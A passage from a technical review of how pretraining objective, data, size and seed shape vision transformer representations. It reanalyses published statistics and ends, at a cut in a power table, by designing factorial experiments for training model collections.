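The evidence that training images make little difference is mixed too. Seven CLIP ViT-L/14 models trained on different web collections varied less in universality than random sets of seven models from the pool (p = .009). This shows only that changing the web collection matters less than changing everything at once. In four small networks from outside the pool, trained with one method on narrower collections, universality was 0.056 for faces, 0.086 for scenes, and 0.102 and 0.106 for two collections of varied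 objects. Those collections also differed in size, but the result suggests that content matters when it is narrow enough.

### Nine transformers from the SLIP family

The nine vision transformers are the most relevant models here, because all of them trained on YFCC15M, a collection of captioned photographs. Some used the image-only SimCLR, some used CLIP, and some used SLIP, which combines the two losses. The CLIP models had lower universality than the other two groups, with $F(2,6) = 3.80$. $F$ compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them. With three groups, the uncorrected p-value has a simple form:

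$$p = \left(1+\frac{2F}{6}\right)^{-3} = \left(1+\frac{7.6}{6}\right)^{-3} \approx .086$$

The reported p-value of .43 is the uncorrected value, about .09, multiplied by five to account for the five tests. If the objective made no difference, a result at least this uneven would still turn up about 9 times in 100. The result therefore only weakly suggests that the objective has an effect, and it gives even less support to the conclusion that there is none.

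The reason is the small number of models. If the objective truly accounted for 38% of the variation, as estimated, three groups of three models would give an uncorrected p-value below .05 only about 36% of the time. Correcting for five tests lowers the threshold to .01, and the p-value would fall below that about 12% of the time. A test this likely to miss a large effect can't show that the effect is absent. To support a claim of no effect, the analyst would need to decide beforehand how small a difference is negligible, then show that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. Even the architecture comparison, with 64 models, has a confidence interval for $\omega^2$ that extends to 0.29.

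The nine models are almost certainly three sizes for each objective. The study lists ViT-Small, ViT-Base and ViT-Large versions of SimCLR, CLIP and SLIP, plus two more ViT-Large models whose names refer to another dataset, CC12M. Leaving those two out gives nine. The published test has six degrees of freedom for error (nine models minus three group averages), so it treats differences between sizes as noise.

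An analysis that estimated the effects of both objective and size would remove this noise, but it would leave only four degrees of freedom. Whether it helps depends on how much of the variation inside the objective groups comes from size. The following values are calculated from the published $F$:

| Share of within-group variation due to size | $F(2,4)$ | Uncorrected p |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | .19 |
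| 33% | 3.8 | .12 |
| 50% | 5.1 | .08 |
| 80% | 12.7 | .02 |
| 90% | 25.3 | .005 |

Accounting for size helps only if size explains at least about half of that variation. Size barely correlated with universality in the full pool, though a consistent trend within one family may not show up in a correlation across 162 very different models. Mahner and colleagues have released the dimensions for every model, so anybody could run this analysis without training any models. The analysis still couldn't distinguish an interaction between objective and size from random variation, because each combination has only one model.

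A more focused test would compare the three CLIP models with the six whose training included an image-only loss. Its uncorrected p-value could be as low as .03, but the comparison would be convincing only if somebody had chosen it before seeing that CLIP came last.

Nine models can be enough to detect an effect when each has a close counterpart. In another experiment, Mahner and colleagues compared nine trained models with versions of the same models trained further to match human judgements of similarity. Average universality rose from 0.203 to 0.258, and it increased in eight of the nine pairs (p = .021). Each pair shares an architecture and its original training, so the differences between models that add noise to the SLIP comparison largely cancel out. The experiment also shows that universality responds to training, although the extra training changed the data as well as the objective.

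### Predicting brain activity

Most of the models in Mahner and colleagues' pool come from an earlier study of the same kind. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (2024), Conwell, Prince and colleagues used matched comparisons to test which properties of a model affect how well it predicts brain responses to images. Architecture and objective made little difference once other factors were held constant, while the training images mattered most.

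This null result concerns one outcome, and the way researchers measure that outcome can hide differences between objectives. They usually fit a regression from a model's features to each recording site, which can give more weight to the features that help prediction. Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, compared results with and without this reweighting. Their self-supervised models matched or beat models trained on category labels in nearly every test. But on a set of images that varied the orientation of objects, the category-trained model corresponded better to one brain region without reweighting, and this difference disappeared with reweighting.

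Brain prediction may also depend on a small part of each representation. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the dimensions most similar to human brain activity were those shared by networks with very different designs. Reducing each network's representation to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. Mahner and colleagues similarly found that models with higher universality predicted macaque recordings better (a correlation of 0.74). Yet the dimensions that other models lacked contributed as much to a model's own similarity structure as the shared ones did. Models trained with different objectives could therefore have quite different representations and still predict the brain equally well.

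### Does similarity carry over to other images?

The title of the study by Ciernik and colleagues appears to contradict these null results. For each of 23 image datasets, they measured the similarity of every pair among their 64 models with CKA. They then asked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. If $\mathbf{s}_A$ lists the similarities of all pairs on dataset $A$, and $\mathbf{s}_B$ does so for $B$, the *consistency* is

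$$\rho(A,B) = \text{corr}(\mathbf{s}_A,\ \mathbf{s}_B)$$

Across all pairs of datasets, consistency averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest for pairs of a supervised model and an image-text model. Architecture made little difference, and model size mattered less than the objective.

Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a representation to particular categories, so that it changes more when the images contain other things. They acknowledge that objective and dataset overlap heavily in their pool of models. The ImageNet-21k models, which were all supervised, had low consistency, while models trained on ImageNet with various objectives did not. This comparison is some evidence against a pure data effect, but it can't separate the effect of captions from that of web images, because none of the image-text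 models were trained on ImageNet.

The measure itself also favours groups whose members differ a lot from each other. Let $V$ be the variance between pairs in their usual similarity, and $E$ the variance of the changes from one dataset to the next. If both are the same on the two datasets, the expected correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{V}{V+E}$$

With $E$ at 0.01, consistency is 0.8 when $V$ is 0.04 but only 0.5 when $V$ is 0.01, even though each pair's similarity is equally stable. This matters here because nearly all the image-text models were very similar to one another, whereas the self-supervised models were trained on very different tasks. In absolute terms, some groups of image-text models and some self-supervised groups were among the most stable in the study. Ciernik and colleagues mention this variety of tasks as a possible explanation, and also that they took vectors from a different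 kind of layer in the self-supervised models.

Even without these problems, the three studies could all be right, because they measured different things:

| Study | Outcome | Result for the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Ciernik and colleagues | Whether pairs of models keep their relative similarity on new images | Largest influence among the factors tested |
| Mahner and colleagues | How much of a model recurs in the rest of the pool, on one image set | Large estimated effects, mostly not significant |
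| Conwell and colleagues | How well a model predicts brain responses | Little difference |

For example, supervised and image-text models might share as many dimensions with the pool as self-supervised models do, but their representations of flowers or medical scans might be less alike. Measuring universality on photographs of everyday objects would not reveal this.

### Missing models, relatives and inflated similarity

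A large pool can still lack the models needed to answer a question. None of the 51 transformers in Mahner and colleagues' pool was trained by masked reconstruction, and only one, a ViT-B/16, was trained with DINO. Their results therefore can't show whether MAE and DINO differ in universality.

The composition of the model pool also affects the outcome. About three quarters of the 162 models were trained with labels or other supervised targets, so a model scores higher if it resembles supervised models. The ranking of models stayed similar when Mahner and colleagues used random fifths of the pool (a median rank correlation of 0.97) or only models from other architecture classes (0.83), but neither check balanced the training objectives.

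Related models add less evidence than their number suggests. The pool includes several SEER networks both before and after fine-tuning, and many of its ResNet-50s share training images. If a pool contains $n$ models in families of $m$, and errors within a family have correlation $r$, it carries roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent models. A hundred models in ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, amount to about 18. This applies when every model in a family shares the same objective, as with the distilled DINOv2 and DINOv3 models. An analyst who treats such models as independent will report an interval that is much too narrow.

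Width and depth can distort similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations, and that the excess grows with the ratio of width to number of images. For random vectors in which every dimension varies equally, linear CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, where $d$ is the width and $n$ is the number of images. With 1,000 images, this gives 0.43 for two models of ViT-Base width and 0.51 for two of ViT-Large width. With 10,000 images, they fall to 0.07 and 0.09. Real representations vary mostly along fewer directions, which makes the excess smaller but harder to predict.

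Depth adds to the problem when researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two ViT-Base models have 144 pairs of layers and two ViT-Large models have 576, so the larger models have more chances of a high score. If the CLIP models in a pool are mostly ViT-Large and the DINO models mostly ViT-Base, the CLIP models could appear more alike than the DINO models for this reason alone.

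Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the images in one model's representation many times and recalculating the score. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, the calibrated score for a measure with a maximum of 1 is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

When the reported figure is the best match over all layers, each shuffle has to repeat the whole search. This procedure was applied to 204 pairs of vision and language models, for which earlier work had found that more capable models had more similar representations. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on which images are nearest neighbours, because that measure's chance level depends on the number of neighbours rather than the width.

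Ciernik and colleagues compared one layer per model, so the search over layers doesn't affect their results, but width might. Pairs of wide models would score slightly higher on every dataset, which would make the ranking of pairs look more consistent than it is. They got similar results with two other measures, a version of CKA that emphasises nearby images and a rank correlation of pairwise distances, but neither removes the effect of width. Calibration would remove most of that effect, but not the similarity that comes from shared training images, because shuffling destroys that similarity along with any that comes from the objective.

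## Collections of vision transformers trained to a plan

Public checkpoints usually don't include every model an analyst needs. Researchers can instead train a collection under common rules and decide beforehand what will vary. Several groups have done this with vision transformers, but mostly to study augmentation, brain activity or the weights themselves, so the pretraining objective varies little in their collections.

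The largest early example is *How to train your ViT?* (2021). It combined seven levels of augmentation, two of regularisation and two of weight decay into 28 settings, and applied them across several model sizes and training lengths, patch widths of 16 and 32 pixels, and both ImageNet and ImageNet-21k. The release contains more than 50,000 models. Its best-known result is that suitable augmentation and more compute can make up for having ten times less data. Because every model learned from category labels, comparisons within the collection can't isolate the effect of the objective, but they can measure how much supervised results change when only the recipe changes.

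### Ten pretraining runs with two objectives

Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, pretrained ten ViT-S/16 models on ImageNet, seven with category labels and three with SimCLR. All ten had the same number of epochs (90), optimiser, learning rate and weight decay. The weights of the two groups differ clearly:

| Property of the pretrained weights | Supervised (7 runs) | SimCLR (3 runs) |
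|---|---|---|
| Norm | 1,636 ± 248 | 2,568 ± 224 |
| Kurtosis | 0.85 ± 0.24 | 3.06 ± 0.22 |
| Skewness | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Distance between two runs | 2,689 ± 425 | 3,640 ± 164 |

Kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and rises when a few weights are extreme. The groups differ in kurtosis by about nine standard deviations, far too much for the seed to explain. The distance between SimCLR runs adds little evidence, because two unrelated vectors, each with a norm of 2,568, would be about 3,630 apart.

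The table compares two training recipes that differ in more than the objective. The supervised runs used batches of 256 or 512 images and the SimCLR runs used batches of 96 or 128, so over 90 epochs the SimCLR models made two to five times as many updates. More updates alone can make weights grow, and the weight decay here was too weak to prevent it. In the usual version of AdamW, these settings would shrink the weights by only about 10% over a million updates. Falk and colleagues also list mixing and erasing of images only for the supervised models.

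Falk and colleagues used one seed for two supervised runs with different batch sizes, which allows a partial check. If the run with more updates also has a much larger norm, the objective probably explains less of the gap.

### The spread in supervised accuracy

Falk and colleagues summarise the supervised models' ImageNet accuracy as 68.39 ± 4.85%. That would be an alarming spread for runs that differ only in seed and batch size, but it doesn't fit their own list of results:

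| Seed | Batch size | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 256 | 67.46 |
| 6312 | 256 | 69.58 |
| 6312 | 512 | 70.99 |
| 1957 | 512 | 71.42 |
| 2517 | 512 | 70.11 |
| 3753 | 512 | 70.05 |
| 7853 | 512 | 69.02 |

The seven listed accuracies have a mean of 69.80% and a standard deviation of 1.31 points. No seven numbers within their range could have a standard deviation above about 2.1, so the reported 4.85 can't describe these models. It may include other checkpoints or be a mistake. The paper also mentions a best accuracy of 72.4%, which isn't in the list.

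The five runs with a batch size of 512 differ only in seed, and their standard deviation is 0.93 points. If that estimate is right, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Seed variation alone could then produce the 1.41 points gained by doubling the batch size for seed 6312, and could easily produce the 0.6-point ImageNet gap that Liu and colleagues measured between CLIP and DINO. With only five runs, though, the 0.93 is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.7 points.

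Falk and colleagues also suggest that seeds that do well under one objective do well under the other. Three seeds appear in both groups and rank in the same order, but this would happen by chance one time in six. The worst of the three was also trained with the smaller batch in the SimCLR group.

### What the 240 fine-tuned models add

Falk and colleagues fine-tuned each of the ten models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using all 24 combinations of three learning rates, two optimisers, two kinds of classification head and two seeds for the head. The table gives average accuracy with a linear head.

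| Optimiser and learning rate | Supervised (%) | SimCLR (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 0.003 | 79.89 | 78.24 | 1.65 |
| AdamW, 0.001 | 83.73 | 78.25 | 5.48 |
| AdamW, 0.0001 | 83.12 | 67.39 | 15.73 |
| SGD, 0.003 | 76.04 | 58.54 | 17.50 |
| SGD, 0.001 | 68.90 | 51.80 | 17.10 |
| SGD, 0.0001 | 5.24 | 17.04 | −11.80 |

For anyone studying objectives, the most useful result in the collection is that the supervised models' lead depends on how the models were fine-tuned. The lead ranges from under 2 points to over 17, and it reverses in the bottom row of the table, where neither group learned much. With each group at its best setting in the table, the lead is 5.5 points.

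The paper's summary gives 78.9% for supervised pretraining and 74.8% for SimCLR, but it leaves out every model below 65%. This cutoff removes all the SimCLR models fine-tuned with SGD and keeps at least 42 of the supervised ones. If we compare only models fine-tuned with AdamW and leave none out, the gap is 7.7 points instead of 4.1.

The same selection affects a claim about how far the weights move during fine-tuning. The supervised models moved an average of 277 units and the SimCLR models 501, which Falk and colleagues read as a sign that supervised pretraining prepares a model better for fine-tuning. But models fine-tuned with SGD moved only about 3 units, and nearly all of those that passed the cut-off were supervised. The published averages imply that supervised models fine-tuned with AdamW moved about 430 units, so most of the gap comes from the choice of optimiser.

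None of the 240 models is new evidence about pretraining, because each inherits whatever its parent learned. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variance between pretraining runs with the same objective, and $\sigma_f^2$ the variance among models fine-tuned from one run. The difference between the two groups' averages then has variance

$$\text{Var} = \left(\frac{1}{7}+\frac{1}{3}\right)\left(\sigma_p^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{24}\right)$$

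Fine-tuning each parent a thousand times would shrink only the last term. There are 120 ways to choose which three of ten runs to label as SimCLR, so a one-sided test that shuffles those labels can't give a p-value below 1/120, or about .008. An analyst who counted all 240 models as independent could report a far smaller p-value from the same ten runs.

The weights show how closely the models are related. A fine-tuned model's weights are typically about ten times closer to its parent's than two parents' weights are to each other. Averaging the weights of models with the same parent sometimes improved accuracy, but averaging across parents never gave an accuracy above 1%, which is chance level, even with a method for aligning their neurons.

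### Fine-tuned collections from 2026

Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, wanted many trained transformers so that they could teach another network to predict a model's accuracy from its weights. They say that Falk and colleagues released too few models for this, so they fine-tuned 728 of their own on CIFAR-100. All are ViT-S/16 models, and they start from five pretrained backbones:

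- one supervised and one SimCLR model from Falk and colleagues, with 124 fine-tuned versions each
- three supervised models from *How to train your ViT?*, with 160 versions each, pretrained on ImageNet, on ImageNet-21k, or on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet

The fine-tuning grid is wider than before, with four learning rates, four levels of weight decay, three batch sizes and two optimisers. But the collection is less useful than the one it replaces for studying the pretraining objective, because it contains only one SimCLR run and one supervised run with a matching history. With one run of each, the effect of the objective cannot be separated from the effect of the seed. The added backbones vary the pretraining data only under supervised pretraining.

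All five backbones appear in both the training and the test models. A network that predicts accuracy could therefore do well partly by recognising the backbone, and its score doesn't show whether it would work on a new pretraining run.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues built a second collection to vary size without varying the pretraining recipe. They took eight public ViT-B/16 models, seven supervised and one trained with DINO, and made smaller networks from each by keeping the first 6 to 12 layers and the channels, heads and MLP units with the largest weights. Fine-tuning these networks produced 1,015 models with 2 to 86 million parameters, and every backbone appears at every size.

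"Size" in this collection means how much of a large pretrained network remains, so the collection doesn't fully provide the crossing of objective and size that others lack. A small model cut from a DINO network may behave quite differently from one trained with DINO at that size. There is also only one DINO parent network, so the 127 or so models cut from it all come from a single pretraining run.

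### More than 600 models of different sizes and datasets

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 models from scratch, including vision transformers from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Large. Most learned from the labels of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Gokce and Schrimpf used the full datasets and subsets with 1 to 300 images per class, with three seeds for the subsets of 1, 10 and 100 images per class.

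They scored each model on how well it predicts recordings from four visual areas of monkey brains, and on how closely its mistakes resemble those of primates. If $C$ is training compute in units of $10^{13}$ operations, the fitted curves are

$$S_{\text{brain}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

Brain prediction scores level off at about 0.5, where 1 is the highest score possible with these recordings, while similarity in behaviour keeps improving. As compute $C$ grows, the estimated best allocation is to increase the number of training samples roughly as $C^{0.7}$ and the number of parameters as $C^{0.3}$. Most architectures trained for a fixed 100 epochs, so models with more images also trained for longer, and the 0.7 exponent reflects both the number of images and the length of training.

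In a small part of the study, Gokce and Schrimpf varied the objective. They trained a ViT-S and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet separately with labels, SimCLR and DINO, and tracked their scores during training. All the models reached similar final scores. The supervised ViT-S needed many more steps than the self-supervised ones, but the objective had little effect on how quickly the ResNet-50 got there.

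The measured effect of the objective on the ViT-S therefore depends on when training stops. Some of the difference in speed may arise because training is measured in steps, and DINO and SimCLR process several views of each image per step. The comparison also covers only one dataset, one transformer size and one outcome, and earlier studies had already found little difference between objectives on that outcome.

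Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested the same collection on eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people. Prediction scores levelled off with more pretraining on all eight. Public CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, which were not used to fit the curves, reached similar scores. This is consistent with the objective having a small effect, but in these public models the objective is again confounded with data, scale and architecture. The amount of brain data used to fit the predictions affected the scores more than pretraining did.

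### Eight DINOv3 models

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) kept the pretraining objective fixed and varied the rest. They trained eight DINOv3 models and used linear regression to predict people's brain responses to photographs from each model's activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over small volumes of the brain. A dash marks a combination they did not train.

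| Model size | Human-centred photographs, 1.7B | Human-centred photographs, 10M | Satellite images, 10M | Cell images, 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 21M parameters | 0.096 | – | – | – |
| Base, 86M | 0.101 | – | – | – |
| Large, 300M | 0.105 | Best of the three | Lower | Lower |
| Giant, 1.1B | 0.107 | – | – | – |
| 7B | About 0.09 | – | – | – |

The Giant model has roughly 50 times as many parameters as the Small model and scored 0.011 higher, mostly because it better predicted activity in higher brain areas. Training had a larger effect, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.03 to 0.09. That final score is lower than the Small model's, although the paper concludes that the largest models are the most brain-like. The two sets of averages may cover different parts of the brain, in which case they cannot be compared.

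The paper's text and graphs show that all three image types made the models more brain-like. Human-centred photographs did best, in both early visual and prefrontal areas. Models trained on them also scored highest on two other measures, of how well a model's layers follow the order of brain areas and the timing of brain responses. Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because people see such scenes. The brain data are also responses to everyday photographs, so part of the advantage may come from testing the models on images like those they were trained on.

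Raugel and colleagues report p-values below .001 for these differences. With only eight people scanned, their paired test across people can't give a two-sided p-value below .008, so the analysis must have used more numerous samples, such as brain locations or checkpoints. The p-values don't reflect variation between training runs, because each combination was trained only once.

Their paper says that size, training and image type affect the scores both independently and in interaction. Checkpoints saved during each run do let them study how training length interacts with size and with image type. They can't do the same for size and image type together. To find out whether satellite images hurt small models more than large ones, they would need

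$$\big[Y(\text{Large, satellite}) - Y(\text{Large, human})\big] - \big[Y(\text{Small, satellite}) - Y(\text{Small, human})\big]$$

and the third term is missing. Every such calculation lacks at least one model, because size varies only in the left column of the table and image type only in the Large row. A formula with no interaction at all needs eight numbers here: one overall level, four differences between sizes and three between image sets. With eight models, it would fit perfectly whether or not an interaction existed.

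Even the step from 1.7 billion to 10 million photographs doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the batch size also fell from 4,096 to 2,048 and the number of passes over the images rose from about 12 to about 1,000.

### Combinations that are still missing

The table covers the collections described in this section. Two other families vary both the objective and the model size while keeping the training images fixed. The Web-SSL models all use the same web images, and the SLIP models all use the same captioned photographs, though SLIP has one run per combination of objective and size.

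| Combination | Closest collection | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Several objectives on the same images | Gokce and Schrimpf: labels, SimCLR and DINO with a ViT-S | Image-text contrastive training, captioning and masked reconstruction |
| Objective and seed | Falk and colleagues: seven supervised runs and three SimCLR runs | A third objective, and equal batch sizes |
| Objective and size | Kalogeropoulos and colleagues: supervised and DINO models cut to many sizes | Models pretrained at each size with each objective |
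| Objective and training images | Raugel and colleagues: several image sets, DINOv3 only | A second objective on the same image sets |
| Objective and patch size | *How to train your ViT?*: widths of 16 and 32 pixels, labels only | Any other objective at two patch sizes |
| Size and image type | Raugel and colleagues: satellite and cell images at size Large | Satellite or cell images at any other size |
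| Objective, images and size together, with repeated seeds | None | Every combination, even with two levels of each factor |

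## Designing a factorial collection of vision transformers

A *factorial design* fills the gaps in the existing collections by training every combination of the chosen levels:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Objective | Classification, CLIP, DINO, MAE |
| Training images | ImageNet, EcoSet |
| Patch width | 16 and 32 pixels |
| Seed | Three in every combination |

The first three factors give 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells, and three seeds per cell give 48 runs. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 would be closer to current practice than DINO and CLIP, but their mixed losses would make any difference harder to interpret.

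Every model is a ViT-Base with 224-pixel inputs, one class token, four registers and the same position encoding. Each is trained from random weights rather than distilled, because models distilled from the same teacher aren't independent runs. At a given patch width, training uses the same number of operations for every objective, and each learning-rate schedule runs to completion.

The two image sets should also be the same size, say 1.28 million photographs each. Otherwise, models trained on the same number of samples will see each image in the smaller set more often. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) trained each of its from-scratch CLIP models on 29 million samples, which is ten passes over a set of 2.9 million images but about 78 passes over the study's pool of 373,528.

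No single learning rate or batch size suits all four losses, so each loss gets the same number of tuning trials rather than the same settings. The design therefore compares whole training recipes. Measuring the effect of the loss alone requires making part of the recipe, such as colour augmentation, a separate factor.

The outcome can be any number measured on a trained model, such as probe accuracy or the faithfulness of a circuit. The test photographs should not come from either training set, since an ImageNet test would favour the models trained on ImageNet.

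### When labels or captions are missing

A more obvious pair of image sets, ImageNet and a web collection such as DataComp, would leave 4 of the 16 cells empty. CLIP couldn't train on ImageNet because it has no captions, and a classifier couldn't train on the web images because they have no category labels.

An experimenter could drop those cells. Classification and CLIP would then share no images, and comparing them would require a correction for the images, estimated from DINO and MAE:

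$$\big[\bar{Y}(\text{class.},\ \text{ImageNet}) - \bar{Y}(\text{CLIP},\ \text{web})\big] - \big[\bar{Y}(\text{DINO and MAE},\ \text{ImageNet}) - \bar{Y}(\text{DINO and MAE},\ \text{web})\big]$$

This works only if a change of images has the same effect under every objective, which is one of the things the design should test. It is also less precise, since with seed standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) rises from $0.41\sigma$ to $0.71\sigma$.

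ImageNet and EcoSet both have category labels, so only the captions are missing, and a captioning model can write them. However, these captions would carry information from the captioner's own training, as in the experiments of Santurkar and colleagues. Using one captioner for both sets stops the source of this information from varying with the images, but CLIP could still beat DINO because of it. Three extra CLIP runs with captions from a weaker captioner would show how much the choice of captioner affects CLIP's results.

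Captions built from the labels, such as "a photo of a goldfish", bring in no outside information, but they work poorly with CLIP's loss. In a batch of 4,096 ImageNet photographs, each image shares its caption with about four others, and the loss would treat all four as wrong matches.

COCO and ImageNet-Captions both have photographs with labels and human text. COCO has only about 120,000 training images. ImageNet-Captions matches about 460,000 ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr text, which is enough to check the generated captions but not enough for the whole design. The best compromise is to run all 48 models with generated captions and repeat a few CLIP runs on ImageNet-Captions, once with the human text and once with generated captions for the same photographs.

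One mismatch remains. The two sets use different categories, so for the classifiers a change of images is also a change of labels.

### The linear model

Let $Y_{ijks}$ be the outcome for objective $i$, image set $j$, patch width $k$ and seed $s$. The model splits it into an overall average, the effects of the factors, and seed error:

$$Y_{ijks} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_k + (\alpha\beta)_{ij} + (\alpha\gamma)_{ik} + (\beta\gamma)_{jk} + (\alpha\beta\gamma)_{ijk} + \varepsilon_{ijks}$$

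The *main effects* $\alpha_i$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma_k$ measure how far each level's average lies from the overall average $\mu$. Terms with two Greek letters are two-way interactions. For example, $(\alpha\beta)_{ij}$ is how much better or worse objective $i$ does on image set $j$ than the main effects predict. The three-letter term lets that extra amount vary with patch width. Each kind of effect sums to zero over the levels of any one of its factors, and the seed error $\varepsilon_{ijks}$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$.

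These terms have 16 free parameters in total, one per cell, so the 48 runs leave 32 degrees of freedom for estimating $\sigma$. With one seed per cell, no degrees of freedom would remain. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) crosses five architectures with six training configurations but trains all 30 networks with seed 42, so its vision panel can't separate an interaction from ordinary variation between runs.

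In a balanced design, the estimated difference between two objectives is a difference between two plain averages, each over 12 runs:

$$\hat{\alpha}_A - \hat{\alpha}_B = \bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B$$

The other factors cancel because both averages contain the same image sets and patch widths in the same proportions. Failed runs upset this balance. Suppose models score 10 points higher on ImageNet than on EcoSet, and two of CLIP's six EcoSet runs crash. CLIP's plain average then contains six ImageNet runs and four EcoSet runs, which raises it by one point. Averaging within each cell and then across cells avoids this error as long as every cell keeps at least one run.

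The model also assumes that seeds cause the same amount of variation in every cell. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three kinds of network on three small image datasets with 50 seeds per combination, and the standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points. An analyst should therefore estimate $\sigma$ separately for each objective before deciding whether to pool the estimates.

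Reusing the same three seeds in every cell costs nothing and may help. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) pairs its transformer runs so that both members share initial weights, data order and dropout masks. If results from the same seed have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average difference over $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

A correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ between paired runs would halve the variance of their difference, the same gain as doubling the number of seeds. But $\rho$ may be close to zero, because training with two different losses probably makes identical starting weights diverge quickly. Models with different patch widths can't share all their starting weights, since their patch matrices differ in size. The number of runs should therefore be chosen as if pairing had no benefit.

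### Halving the runs

Each extra two-level factor doubles the number of cells. A *fractional factorial design* trains only some of them, chosen so that the main effects remain balanced. Take four factors with two levels each: objective, images, patch width and augmentation. The full design has 16 cells, and this half has eight:

| Objective | Images | Patch width (px) | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
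| DINO | ImageNet | 16 | Crops only |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 16 | Crops and colour |
| DINO | EcoSet | 16 | Crops and colour |
| CLIP | EcoSet | 16 | Crops only |
| DINO | ImageNet | 32 | Crops and colour |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 32 | Crops only |
| DINO | EcoSet | 32 | Crops only |
| CLIP | EcoSet | 32 | Crops and colour |

The design can be built by coding the levels of each factor as −1 and +1, listing all eight combinations of the first three factors, and setting the fourth to the product of the three codes. CLIP and DINO each appear four times, and each image set, patch width and kind of augmentation appears twice with each of them. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives the same layout for an industrial experiment on acid, catalyst, temperature and monomer concentration.

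However, some effects now have identical columns of codes, so the eight cells give an estimate of only their sum. Statisticians call such effects *aliased*.

| Effect of interest | Shares its estimate with |
|---|---|
| Objective | Images × patch width × augmentation |
| Images | Objective × patch width × augmentation |
| Patch width | Objective × images × augmentation |
| Augmentation | Objective × images × patch width |
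| Objective × images | Patch width × augmentation |
| Objective × patch width | Images × augmentation |
| Objective × augmentation | Images × patch width |

The four-way interaction is aliased with the overall average. More seeds don't remove any of this aliasing. If the objective's effect is 3 points larger on EcoSet, and an unrelated interaction between patch width and augmentation is worth −3 points, the estimated interaction between objective and dataset will be zero however many seeds each cell has.

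Fractional designs rely on the unwanted effect in each pair being small. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* recommends, for medical trials, choosing runs so that important effects are aliased only with effects that should be negligible. Three-way interactions may be negligible here, so the main effects in the top four rows are fairly safe, but the effects in the bottom three rows are not. Moutakanni and colleagues found that removing colour changes mattered less as the dataset grew, which is an interaction between images and augmentation. If the two image sets differed in size, this interaction could be mistaken in the eight-cell design for one between objective and patch width.

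Four more training runs can fix this. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the method for a general four-factor design, which is to repeat the four runs from one level of the factor of interest at its other level. Here, that means training CLIP in the four settings that so far have only a DINO model. With 12 of the 16 cells filled, and assuming no three-way interactions, every two-way interaction that involves the objective can be estimated separately. But the extra runs don't make the estimates more precise. According to NIST, each coefficient has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{8}$ with one run per cell, the same as for eight balanced runs, rather than the $\sigma/\sqrt{12}$ that 12 balanced runs would give.

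Halving the original four-objective design causes a bigger problem. To keep the design balanced, models for two of the objectives would train on ImageNet with 16-pixel patches and on EcoSet with 32-pixel patches, and models for the other two would use the opposite pairings. Any comparison between the two groups would then confound a main effect of the objective with the interaction between image dataset and patch size. For a study of objectives, dropping one objective is better than dropping half of the cells.

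### Precision and the number of seeds

A difference between the averages of $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs has standard error

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

The collection from Falk and colleagues has seven supervised runs and three SimCLR runs, so the difference between the two objectives' means has a standard error of 0.69σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs with the same objective. Five runs of each would have reduced this to 0.63σ for about the same compute. The uneven split makes the ten runs as informative as 8.4 evenly divided ones.

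For an experiment to detect a difference four times in five at the 5% significance level, the difference must be at least about 2.8 standard errors. The table applies this to the 48-run design with two values of $\sigma$. The lower, 0.46 points, is the standard deviation Huang measured for a ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-100. The higher, 0.93, comes from Falk and colleagues' five supervised ImageNet runs, which differ only in seed.

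| Question about two objectives | Runs compared | Standard error | Detectable difference, σ = 0.46 | Detectable difference, σ = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
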